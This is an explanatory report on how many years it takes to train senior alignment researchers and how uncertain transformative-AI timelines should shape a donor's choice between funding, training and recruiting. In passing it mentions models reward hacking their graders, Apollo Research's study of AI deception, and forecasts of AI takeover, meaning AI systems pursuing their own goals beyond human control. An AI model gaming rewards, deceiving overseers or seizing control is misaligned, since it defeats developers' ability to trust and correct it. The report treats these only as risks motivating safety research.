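# How long it takes to train senior alignment researchers, and what that means if transformative AI is near

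## The problem of slow training and an uncertain deadline

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ people to do it, and private donors pay for part of it. Their grants can reach a research group within weeks, but a newcomer usually needs years to learn to choose problems and supervise others. Nobody knows how many years are left before AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation.

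A donor with one million dollars to give in December 2026 could pay current alignment researchers, train newcomers, or recruit experienced scientists and engineers from other fields. The first option funds direct work, which is alignment research itself. Training and recruiting are capacity building, which increases the number or skill of the people who do direct work. The research that capacity building leads to comes later, and may come too late.

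Money for a working researcher might cover a salary, computing time or an assistant. Money for newcomers usually funds fellowships, which are training programmes of a few months in which each person does a research project under a mentor. Money for recruiting could cover a year's salary for a physicist or security engineer who is changing fields, or the cost of finding and persuading such people. Grants often combine these options (a funded research group may well take on a trainee), but the options are easier to compare one at a time.

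### Junior and senior researchers

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, says he expects two current efforts to help for the next few generations of models. One is fixing reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the task's designers wanted. The other is building better graders, the systems that assign those scores. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If he is right, the field needs people who can find new approaches as well as people who can carry out the present ones.

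Suppose a laboratory suspects that its grader gives high marks to wrong answers that sound right. A junior researcher can be assigned to write a few hundred persuasive wrong answers, run the grader on them, count the errors and report the result. A senior researcher can choose research problems, carry them through without guidance and supervise others. In this example, that means suspecting the flaw in the first place, judging that it matters more than the other things the group could study, and deciding how large a test would settle the question. It also means noticing if the wrong answers all share a giveaway that makes the grader look more accurate than it is. A good part of the difference between junior and senior researchers is research taste, the ability to tell which research questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

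The boundary is blurred, because no exam marks it and a person can be senior on one topic but need a lot of help on the next. Still, a donor comparing the three options needs some point at which to count training as finished. Independence is a sensible choice, because an independent researcher adds to the field's supply of supervision instead of drawing on it.

Lead time is the time between spending resources on a person and that person working as a senior researcher. It is close to zero for someone who is already senior and years for a newcomer. It is probably somewhere in between for an experienced scientist from another field, who already knows how to run a project and probably how to manage people, but has to learn what alignment researchers have tried and why it failed. The case for recruiting them depends heavily on exactly how long this takes, which is an empirical question.

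### Why money and people arrive at different speeds

Money is easy to store and redirect, so the donor can hold the million for a year, watch what happens and then send it wherever it seems most useful. Skill is hard to store or redirect, and doubling a fellow's stipend does not halve the time the fellow needs to learn. Ten people with one year of experience each are also no substitute for one person with ten years. A field that is short of senior researchers therefore cannot fix the shortage quickly, even with much more money.

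Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this to the case in which AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027. It argues that the people trying to reduce the risk would then probably run short of talent before funding, because they would have so little time to start projects or to train and onboard researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the note rough, and its argument concerns tens of billions of dollars, whereas our donor may find a good group that can use a single million at once. The donor still faces a difficulty, because a near deadline makes one more senior researcher more valuable but also harder to train in time.

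In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord lists activities that can have large benefits, but only after a number of years. They include completing a PhD, making a major career change and training promising students in AI safety. He thinks most activities on the list would be less valuable than quicker ones if judged only on the next three years. He doesn't estimate how long each activity takes to produce results, so the list gives a donor a general direction but no numbers.

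### What the deadline is

The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord offers two other markers for it: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He picks this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, so for many purposes it is better if they produce results before then. A newcomer who becomes a senior researcher after the deadline may still find useful things to do, but will be too late for the work that had to be done before it.

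Ord admits that the threshold is vague. He compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but which has no clear edge once they are climbing into it. This vagueness matters little for a decision about training, because it adds only some months to the decades of uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive.

A timeline distribution expresses that larger uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the dates when transformative AI might arrive. Its median is the date that arrival is equally likely to come before or after. Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% after January 2037. The first two terms add up to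 63%, so the median falls in the second, and Kokotajlo's was 2030.

The donor needs to know more than the median of 2030, which on its own makes the forecast seem far more confident than it was. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

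### How far the forecasts differ

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave the same median in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, although he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

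The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median had been 2027 since 2022, but it moved to 2028 by April 2025, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to 2030 by November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for a lesser milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

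The largest jump came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR also estimates that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI.

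That forecast is worth taking seriously, but it is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, which is a wide range. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November at under 4%, and they have not yet settled why the model failed to predict it. However, several cruder methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The result therefore does not depend on one model, although most of the methods rely on the same recent burst of progress.

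Christiano's forecast concerns yet another event, AI takeover. Paul Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his November 2026 lectures in Toronto with the statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals, are in charge as humans are today, and cannot be stopped. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if development continues as rapidly as possible, and he hopes that governments will slow it down. Takeover is a narrower event than transformative AI, since AI might become able to take over and never do so. Anyone who accepts his estimate should therefore put the chance of transformative AI within three years, at full speed, at one half or more. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if nobody slows down.

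The late end of the range comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the experts' median for artificial general intelligence as 2050. The institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and if so in what year. That agreement may well come later than the AI itself. The definition is also demanding. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the AI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

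The table converts these forecasts into the two horizons that matter most to the donor, as far as the published figures allow. It keeps each forecaster's definition of the event.

| Forecast | Event | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 10–20% | below 50% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28–50% | about 76% |
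| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | below 50% | below 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | at least 35–65%, at full speed | higher |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | about 50%, at full speed | higher |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events and partly because those in the last two rows are conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, assuming no government or company chooses to slow down. Donors should shift such forecasts somewhat later to account for the chance that some will.

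Forecasters' track records, however, are a reason to trust the panel's 2050 date less, particularly as the panel answered before METR's estimate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This evidence is limited, because skill at predicting the next year and a half of progress may not carry over to the date of an event that nobody has seen. In July, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the year's evidence of acceleration in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and found it less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with messy real-world tasks.

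No single forecast is reliable enough to base a grant on. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by three years and then most of the way back in less time than it takes to train a newcomer. Someone who entered the field in November 2025, when that median was 2030, had been learning for only one year when Lifland and colleagues published their update.

The donor therefore has to choose without knowing the deadline, and with only a rough idea of the lead time. If the lead time were six years, to take a figure purely for illustration, a newcomer who starts now would become a senior researcher at the end of 2032. The chance that the deadline will have passed by then is 63% on Kokotajlo's distribution of March 2026, and between 20% and 50% on Ord's. Both figures would be much lower if the lead time were two years, as might be possible for an experienced recruit. The donor needs to know how the ranking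 of the three options (paying researchers already at work, training newcomers, recruiting from other fields) depends on the lead time of each and on when transformative AI arrives.

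## The stages from newcomer to senior researcher

A newcomer to alignment research usually learns the technical basics, does a fellowship, and then takes an extension or a first job. These early stages have fixed dates and published admission figures. The later stages are doing independent projects, leading a project and supervising others. They probably take most of the years, but the evidence on them is mainly expert judgement and a few individual careers.

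### Learning the basics and winning a place

The basics are programming, machine learning, enough statistics to run a fair experiment, and the main arguments about how AI systems could go wrong. How long they take to learn depends mostly on what a person has already studied. 80,000 Hours says in its *AI safety technical research career review* that strong software engineers could apply right away for jobs contributing to other people's research, even without a background in machine learning. A school leaver probably needs a degree first.

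The best figures on the next stage come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a large fellowship in Berkeley and London that matches about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors. Fellows have usually done more than finish a first degree. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd says the median fellow is 27. Someone who graduated at 22 would have had five years by then to work, study or do research. About 15% of fellows already have a PhD, while 20% have no bachelor's degree yet. Kidd also says that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average.

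Far more people drop out at entry than at any later point with published figures. Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS had some 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or roughly 5.5%. Rejected applicants can try other fellowships or reapply, and MATS says it routinely takes people who have applied numerous times. But every failed attempt adds months to the lead time.

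### What a fellowship adds

The fellowship itself is short. MATS ran its autumn 2026 cohort for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and has planned twelve weeks for winter 2027. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* programme description, fellows work out a research direction with their mentors and become more independent over time. A fellow who does well finishes with a small piece of research and a mentor who can vouch for it. When MATS asked mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort how strongly they believed their fellows should get support to continue, the average score was 8.1 out of 10.

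A fellowship seems to help careers at least as much through reputation as through skill. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Greater research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The last three can get a person hired sooner without making them a better researcher. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overrepresents those who did well.

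Thomas Larsen, an alumnus of MATS who now works at the AI Futures Project, told MATS that he learned more than three times as fast in the programme as he would have alone. If that is right and typical, twelve weeks in the programme replace about thirty-six weeks of studying alone and save nearly six months. That is a useful saving, but a small part of a process that takes years. A 2024 MATS survey of the first four cohorts suggests savings of a similar size: 14% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% thought by more than six.

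People who know the programme well disagree about whether it teaches judgement. One critic, replying to Kidd's essay, claimed that half of recent fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that the median fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd rejected both claims, pointing out that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all risen. But he agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and think that strategy can come later. If so, a fellowship is better at teaching people to carry out research than to choose which research to do, which is the skill that makes somebody senior.

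### The extension and the first job

About 75% of MATS fellows go on to an extension, by Kidd's count. The extension starts roughly two weeks after the main programme and lasts six to twelve months. Suppose our donor pays for a place in the next cohort open to applicants. MATS will take applications from 17 December 2026 and run the cohort from 1 June to 20 August 2027. An extension would then end between March and September 2028, 15 to 21 months after the donation. By then the fellow will have finished one or two projects and, in most cases, will still need a good deal of guidance.

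In the extension, fellows learn to finish research projects. In the 2025 survey, 12 of the 33 respondents from MATS's eighth round, which had barely ended, had published something since joining. Of the 23 respondents from the sixth round, about a year earlier, 17 had published something and 10 had a paper at a leading conference. The samples are small, but they suggest that a first publication often comes a year or so after the fellowship starts.

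Some people stop progressing after the extension. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS found 61% of its fellows working full-time on AI safety and another 22% doing some safety-related work. A third were doing independent research, which may be a funded project with good advice or a gap between jobs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that many people retrain to a moderate level and then can't get hired, because fast-growing organisations want recruits who will soon be able to lead research and manage others. Employers also find it hard to identify such recruits. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

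Most alumni stay in the field. In December 2026, MATS reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In 2025, it reported 80% for those who had finished before that year. The fall may mean only that some 2025 fellows have not found a job yet. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside count of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, also finds about 80% still working in AI safety. Its author calls this result directional because it rests on quick judgements about public LinkedIn profiles, which cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field may well have removed the fellowship from their profiles. The same count shows 11.1% of alumni going on to a further fellowship, so some people repeat this stage.

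None of these percentages measures seniority, since an alumnus who runs other people's experiments counts the same as one who leads a team. According to MATS, 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that is still active. That is the closest thing to a measure of seniority, but it includes founders who do no research and misses the many senior researchers who never start a company. If the 2,200 applicants of summer 2026 follow the earlier pattern, about 120 will have become fellows, of whom around 90 will stay in the field and about 12 will co-found a start-up.

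### From independent projects to supervising others

After the first job, there are no more cohorts with start and end dates, so the time it takes to become senior has to be estimated. The most useful estimate is from March 2024, when Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that it typically takes around five years to become a research lead. They define a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. They also expect a lead to have a distinctive agenda, which makes their standard slightly more demanding than this report's definition of a senior researcher. The five-year figure is not a measurement but the judgement of Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, based on experience.

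Gleave and colleagues also describe how those years might go for a doctoral student. In the first year or two, the student works closely with someone more experienced, mostly on that person's ideas, and learns to implement experiments and write them up. The student then moves on to projects of their own, which later turn into an agenda that a junior researcher could join. The progression should be much the same outside universities, although someone at a company may spend far longer in the first phase if managers choose all the projects.

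The second phase is hard to shorten because feedback on ideas is scarce. According to the same account, testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced mentor can tell almost at once how promising it is. Someone who brings a mentor one idea a week gets about 26 judgements in the time it takes to test one idea alone. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. At that rate, a twelve-week fellowship provides six hours, a twelve-month extension another 26, and five years about 130. Fellowship mentors often meet their fellows weekly, which would bring the total for the fellowship and extension to 64 hours, about half the five-year figure.

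In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency that includes a two-year staff post for capable researchers who need an institution where they can develop an independent agenda. MATS presents the post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. It will take at most 30 residents a year across the Residency's three tracks, compared with about 120 fellows in a single cohort.

People who don't get past this stage rarely leave the field. They keep doing useful work on problems someone else has chosen, and many prefer it. Gleave and colleagues stress that people in such roles can contribute as much as research leads, or more. A donor counting future supervisors should still leave them out.

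### Doctorates compared with fellowships

Gleave argues for doctorates as a way to learn to choose research problems. Students at a strong department can learn from older students, postdocs, and professors with ten or more years of research experience, and can compare their judgements. The department also expects students to come up with their own ideas and gives them three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas. Independent researchers have this freedom but usually no mentor. Research engineers have colleagues and pick up engineering skills faster than doctoral students, but they often work on an agenda set by their superiors.

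*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctorate in Germany, makes the opposite case. It argues that most academic papers change nothing outside academia, partly because students can't see which problems matter inside AI companies. Students also lack the computing power and model access that much of the important work needs. Projects run for months or years before anyone can say whether they worked, and the supervisor may not be an expert in the topic. The degree takes three to seven years depending on the country, and many students are unhappy. The essay also notes that the people who lead interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

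The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists building research taste among the good reasons to do one. Gleave and colleagues concede that most criticisms of doctorates are correct but think the alternatives are usually worse. Both put great weight on the quality of the mentor, so their real disagreement is about how likely a student is to find a good one at a university compared with a company or nonprofit. Those odds have probably changed since 2024, and one commenter on Gleave's essay was already worried that academics willing to supervise alignment students were leaving for industry.

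One commenter replied to Gleave and colleagues that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave answered that even a mediocre programme teaches habits such as using a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals, which he often finds missing in work by people without such training. He acknowledged that doctoral students may turn out well partly because of who is admitted. Another commenter thought five years as a research engineer built research skill about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better.

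Gleave also observes that most research leads at industrial labs seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence about training, because those labs used to ask for the degree. In 2018 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a machine-learning PhD because the field most lacked people with one (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). By 2024, commenters on Gleave's essay were saying that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without one. None of these sources compares similar people who took different routes, so it's hard to conclude more than that a PhD is a reasonable way to spend the five years.

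Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. A new PhD in machine learning therefore has much, but not all, of what a senior alignment researcher needs.

Some people combine these routes. Johannes Treutlein, for example, did MATS in summer 2022, then began a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai (2024) advises people to apply for doctorates if they have just finished a fellowship and have no firm plans, partly because they can leave if something better turns up. Someone who applies in December doesn't start until the following September. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) suggests that personal fit matters even more for doctorates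 than for most career choices, because they can be hard emotionally as well as intellectually.

### Three careers with dates

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI systems. He says he discovered the subject in his first week of university in 2015, when someone gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then a master's in machine learning, and began a PhD in the same field to prepare for alignment work. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid him to do alignment research on the side. He paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for the kind of deception that worried him most, and founded Apollo that year. He says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

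Lead time depends heavily on where you start counting. Hobbhahn's path to Apollo took about a year from his first alignment grant, but eight years from his first week at university.

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, did not do a doctorate. He finished a three-year degree at Cambridge in 2020, turned down a career in finance and spent a year on three alignment internships. He thinks the first had almost no direct impact, but he values the second, at DeepMind, for showing him that alignment research was a real job he could learn to do. Anthropic then hired him, and he worked there under Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. He was supervising others by the winter of 2023–24 at the latest, when he mentored Joseph Bloom in a MATS cohort. He therefore went from graduating to supervising in at most three and a half years, or a little over six from the start of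 his degree, though he had been reading about AI risk since he was 14.

Gleave took the academic route. According to his website, he received a bachelor's degree in 2015, a master's in 2016 and a PhD from Berkeley in 2022. That is seven years from the first degree to the last, although he was doing publishable research on AI safety for several of them.

### Why the fastest cases mislead

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Nanda and Olah were prodigies and put Hobbhahn in a similar class. He said MATS's main job with people like that is to get out of their way. Their careers show a donor what is possible but are a poor guide to what a typical grant will buy. The same goes for the other success stories on MATS's home page, which it selected from the 527 people it had trained by August 2026. By then, Bloom was leading a team at the UK AI Security Institute, no more than about two and a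 half years after his fellowship. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, had become a research scientist at Anthropic and mentored several cohorts of newcomers.

Counting only people who are already senior also underestimates how long training takes, because it leaves out those who will get there later. Suppose 100 people start together, of whom ten become senior after two years, thirty after five, twenty after eight, and forty never do. After three years, there will be ten senior researchers, all of whom took two years, although the median for those who eventually become senior is five. MATS began in late 2021, so even its first fellows have had only about five years, and most of the alumni who will take a long time to become senior haven't done so yet.

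The training times in these cases also leave out earlier study. Whether to count it depends on what the donor is funding. For a grant to someone like Hobbhahn in 2022, the count starts in 2022, because universities had already paid for the earlier years and the donor can't affect them. A programme that persuades first-year undergraduates to consider alignment research has to include the degree, so the one-year figure from the first case doesn't apply. An expanding programme also tends to run out of well-prepared applicants, so its next fifty recruits may need longer than its last fifty.

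### Lead times by starting point

The table below gives lead times in years for people who become senior researchers. It leaves out people who drop out along the way, who reduce the number of senior researchers a donor's funding produces, whatever the lead time. Each measured entry comes from one person's career. The entries for Nanda and Bloom are upper limits, because each may have reached the milestone earlier than the record shows.

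For a graduate who already has the technical basics, the middle figure is Gleave's five years and the high figure is the length of the longest doctorates. Undergraduates need those years plus three or four for a degree. A software engineer can start contributing at once but still has to learn to choose problems, so the four-year figure is a guess, set slightly below the graduate's five. People with a machine-learning doctorate mainly lack practice at supervising and knowledge of which results matter for safety. MATS built its Residency partly for researchers moving in from neighbouring fields. It lasts 6 to 24 months depending on the track, and the middle figure of two years is the top of that range. For established scientists from more distant fields, the table adds a year to learn machine learning, though this estimate has the least evidence behind it.

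| Starting point | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year undergraduate | 6 (measured: Nanda) | 8–9 (judged) | 11 (judged) |
| Graduate with the technical basics | 2.5 (measured: Bloom) | 5 (judged: Gleave and colleagues) | 7 (judged) |
| Experienced software engineer | 2 (judged) | 4 (judged) | 6 (judged) |
| Machine-learning doctorate, finished or nearly so, new to alignment | 1 (measured: Hobbhahn) | 2 (judged) | 4 (judged) |
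| Established scientist from a more distant field | 2 (judged) | 3 (judged) | 5 (judged) |

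## How a delay reduces the value of training

A donor can compare these lead times by estimating each person's productive years, the expected time they will work as a senior researcher before transformative AI arrives. Productive years depend on lead time and the timeline distribution, and in the simplest case one formula relates all three.

### The formula

Suppose that in every year transformative AI has the same chance, p, of arriving, provided it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through t years without it is then (1 − p)^t. The median wait, M, is the number of years after which that chance has fallen to one half. It follows that 1 − p equals 2^(−1/M), and that the chance of getting through t years is 2^(−t/M). Someone with a lead time of L years therefore becomes senior in time with probability

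2^(−L/M).

To find the productive years, add up the chance that AI still has not arrived at each moment from year L onwards. This is the integral of 2^(−t/M) from L to infinity, which comes to

2^(−L/M) × M/ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. M/ln 2 is the average wait. It is 1.44 times the median, because a few very late arrivals pull the average up. With a constant yearly chance, the average remaining wait never gets shorter, just as a gambler who has failed to roll a six is no closer to rolling one. A trainee who finishes in time can therefore expect as many years of work from then on as a senior researcher can expect from today.

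The gap between the median and the average also matters outside research. In *Til death or the Singularity* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks AI agents far better than the best humans in every field will probably exist within seven or eight years. But Cotra puts the expected length of a marriage that begins today at about ten years, on the view that vows should last only until such AI transforms life. The formula M/ln 2 gives a similar average, 10.1 years, for a median of seven years.

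The table shows the formula's results for lead times of one and five years. A three-year median is close to the earliest current forecasts, and a twelve-year median matches Ord's date of 2038.

| Median wait | Yearly chance of arrival | Lead time | Chance of finishing in time | Productive years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 1 year | 79% | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 21% | 5 years | 31% | 1.4 |
| 12 years | 5.6% | 1 year | 94% | 16.3 |
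| 12 years | 5.6% | 5 years | 75% | 13.0 |

With a three-year median, a recruit who needs one year is worth 2.5 times as much as a newcomer who needs five, so our donor could pay up to 2.5 times as much for the recruit. With a twelve-year median, the recruit is worth only 26% more, and a modest difference in cost or talent could outweigh that. Both comparisons assume that the two people are equally likely to become senior and would be equally good once they did.

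The results are also much more sensitive to the forecast when the median is short. Moving the median from three years to four raises the newcomer's productive years from 1.4 to 2.4, while moving it from twelve to thirteen raises them by only about 10%. One-year shifts are common, as the changes in Kokotajlo's medians show.

### Certain and uncertain deadlines

If the donor knew that AI would arrive at the end of year three, five years of training would be worth nothing. If three years is only the median, the training keeps 31% of the value it would have if it took no time, because AI might arrive after year five. Uncertainty also raises the value of training with a twelve-year timeline. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of year twelve, a five-year trainee would get seven of the twelve years, or 58%, compared with 75% if twelve years is the median.

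Ord reasons this way about writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought he had no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait for publication, and people then take another year or more to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within those five years, so the project keeps about 80% of its value. The formula gives 75% for his median of twelve years, so a constant yearly chance is a fair approximation to his distribution over this period. For a four-year median, which was Kokotajlo's in March 2026, the formula gives 42%.

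Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. If the median AI timeline is twelve years, a five-year project has to be at least 1.3 times as good as an immediate one to be worth choosing, and a ten-year project at least 1.8 times as good. These thresholds are low if Ord is right that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

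### When the yearly chance changes

Few forecasters believe that the chance of arrival is the same every year. A common way to relax this assumption is the Weibull distribution, which Ord uses to model the chance that an AI agent fails as a task goes on. It adds a number k to the formula. The yearly chance falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. For a fixed median, the chance of finishing in time becomes 2^(−(L/M)^k). The table shows how k affects this chance for a five-year lead time.

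| Yearly chance of arrival | Median 3 years | Median 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 41% in time, 9.7 productive years | 64% in time, 46 productive years |
| Constant (k = 1) | 31% in time, 1.4 productive years | 75% in time, 13.0 productive years |
| Rising (k = 2) | 15% in time, 0.2 productive years | 89% in time, 8.0 productive years |

If the chance of transformative AI arriving rises over time, its arrival is more likely to fall close to the median date. This is very bad for somebody who needs longer than the median to train. If the median is three years away, a newcomer has about two months of expected work after training. If it is twelve years away, the rising chance makes a newcomer more likely to finish in time but shortens the career that follows. If the chance falls over time, the possible arrival dates are more spread out, so some people finish training too late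 while others have decades to work.

Kokotajlo's distribution fits neither pattern. His figures for presidential terms imply that transformative AI has about an 11% chance of arriving each year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the one after. They leave a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037, whereas a constant yearly chance with the same median would leave 15%. Slower growth in computing power could plausibly explain why the yearly chance rises and then falls. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview, Todd says that AI computing power can keep growing at roughly its current pace until about 2028 and more slowly until 2032. If AI cannot automate its own research by then, progress may stall. Todd told 80,000 Hours that such a plateau could last several decades, though he considers it the slowest of three scenarios. In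 that case, the years a newcomer who starts now spends in training would be among the most likely for transformative AI to arrive, but if it had not arrived by the mid-2030s, they would probably have longer to work than the constant-chance formula predicts.

### Careers, output during training and work after arrival

The formula also leaves out retirement, which is why one entry in the table is 46 years. If somebody will retire R years from now, their productive years are M/ln 2 × (2^(−L/M) − 2^(−R/M)). Suppose a 50-year-old physicist needs one year to retrain, a 25-year-old graduate needs five, and both will retire at 65. With a three-year median, retirement hardly matters, and the physicist has 3.3 productive years to the graduate's 1.4. With a twelve-year median, the graduate has more, 11.3 to 9.1. Recruiting experienced people therefore loses some of its advantage if AI comes late, unless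 the recruits are young or much better at the work.

People also do useful work before they are senior. Suppose a trainee produces a quarter as much as a senior researcher during a five-year lead time. With a three-year median, this adds 0.7 years' worth of senior work to the original 1.4, so about a third of the trainee's total value comes from the training period. With a twelve-year median, it adds 1.1 years to 13.0. If transformative AI is likely to arrive soon, a donor should therefore care a good deal about what trainees work on while they learn, though the time mentors spend on them reduces the gain.

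The assumption that work becomes worthless on arrival is harder to assess. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that what matters is when a person can do the most good, not when AGI arrives, and that if the transition is slow, there may be important things to do for 10 or 15 years afterwards. If work stays fully useful for ten years after arrival, even with a three-year median the five-year trainee has 9.3 useful years and the one-year recruit has 13.3, so the recruit's advantage shrinks from 2.5 times to 1.4 times. But AI might do most alignment research before it transforms anything else. If human work stops being useful one year before arrival, the trainee's 1.4 years fall to 1.1. Ord chose this deadline because he thinks later plans are likely to face serious disruption, which suggests giving work after arrival some value, but much less than full value.

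### The debate over doctorates

A doctorate is the clearest case of a long investment in research skill, and people in the field have argued for years about whether short timelines rule it out. Gleave and colleagues think five years of training looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years. They say the case is much stronger if it is ten years away, because about five years would be left to contribute.

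A commenter objected that "within ten years" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI will arrive about ten years from now, or that there is a 50% chance it arrives by then, in which case it could come in year nine or in year one. The commenter argued that, depending on the distribution, someone who means the latter should start research as soon as possible. The phrase is ambiguous, but a ten-year median does not by itself count against training. With that median, a five-year trainee has a 29% chance of finishing too late, but also gets 10.2 productive years on average, twice as many as Gleave and colleagues allowed for.

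Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world. If a doctorate makes someone's research three times better, doing it for half as long may be a good trade. By the formula, a person who produces nothing for five years and then does research three times as valuable is expected to contribute more than one who starts ordinary research today if the median wait is longer than about 3.2 years. If the doctorate only doubles the value of the research, the median has to be longer than five years. Nobody has measured the multiplier, and it surely varies a lot between students.

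Shorter training can be worthwhile even if transformative AI arrives sooner. Todd calculates that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work after four or five years. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, such a year is worthwhile when the median wait is longer than 3.8 years.

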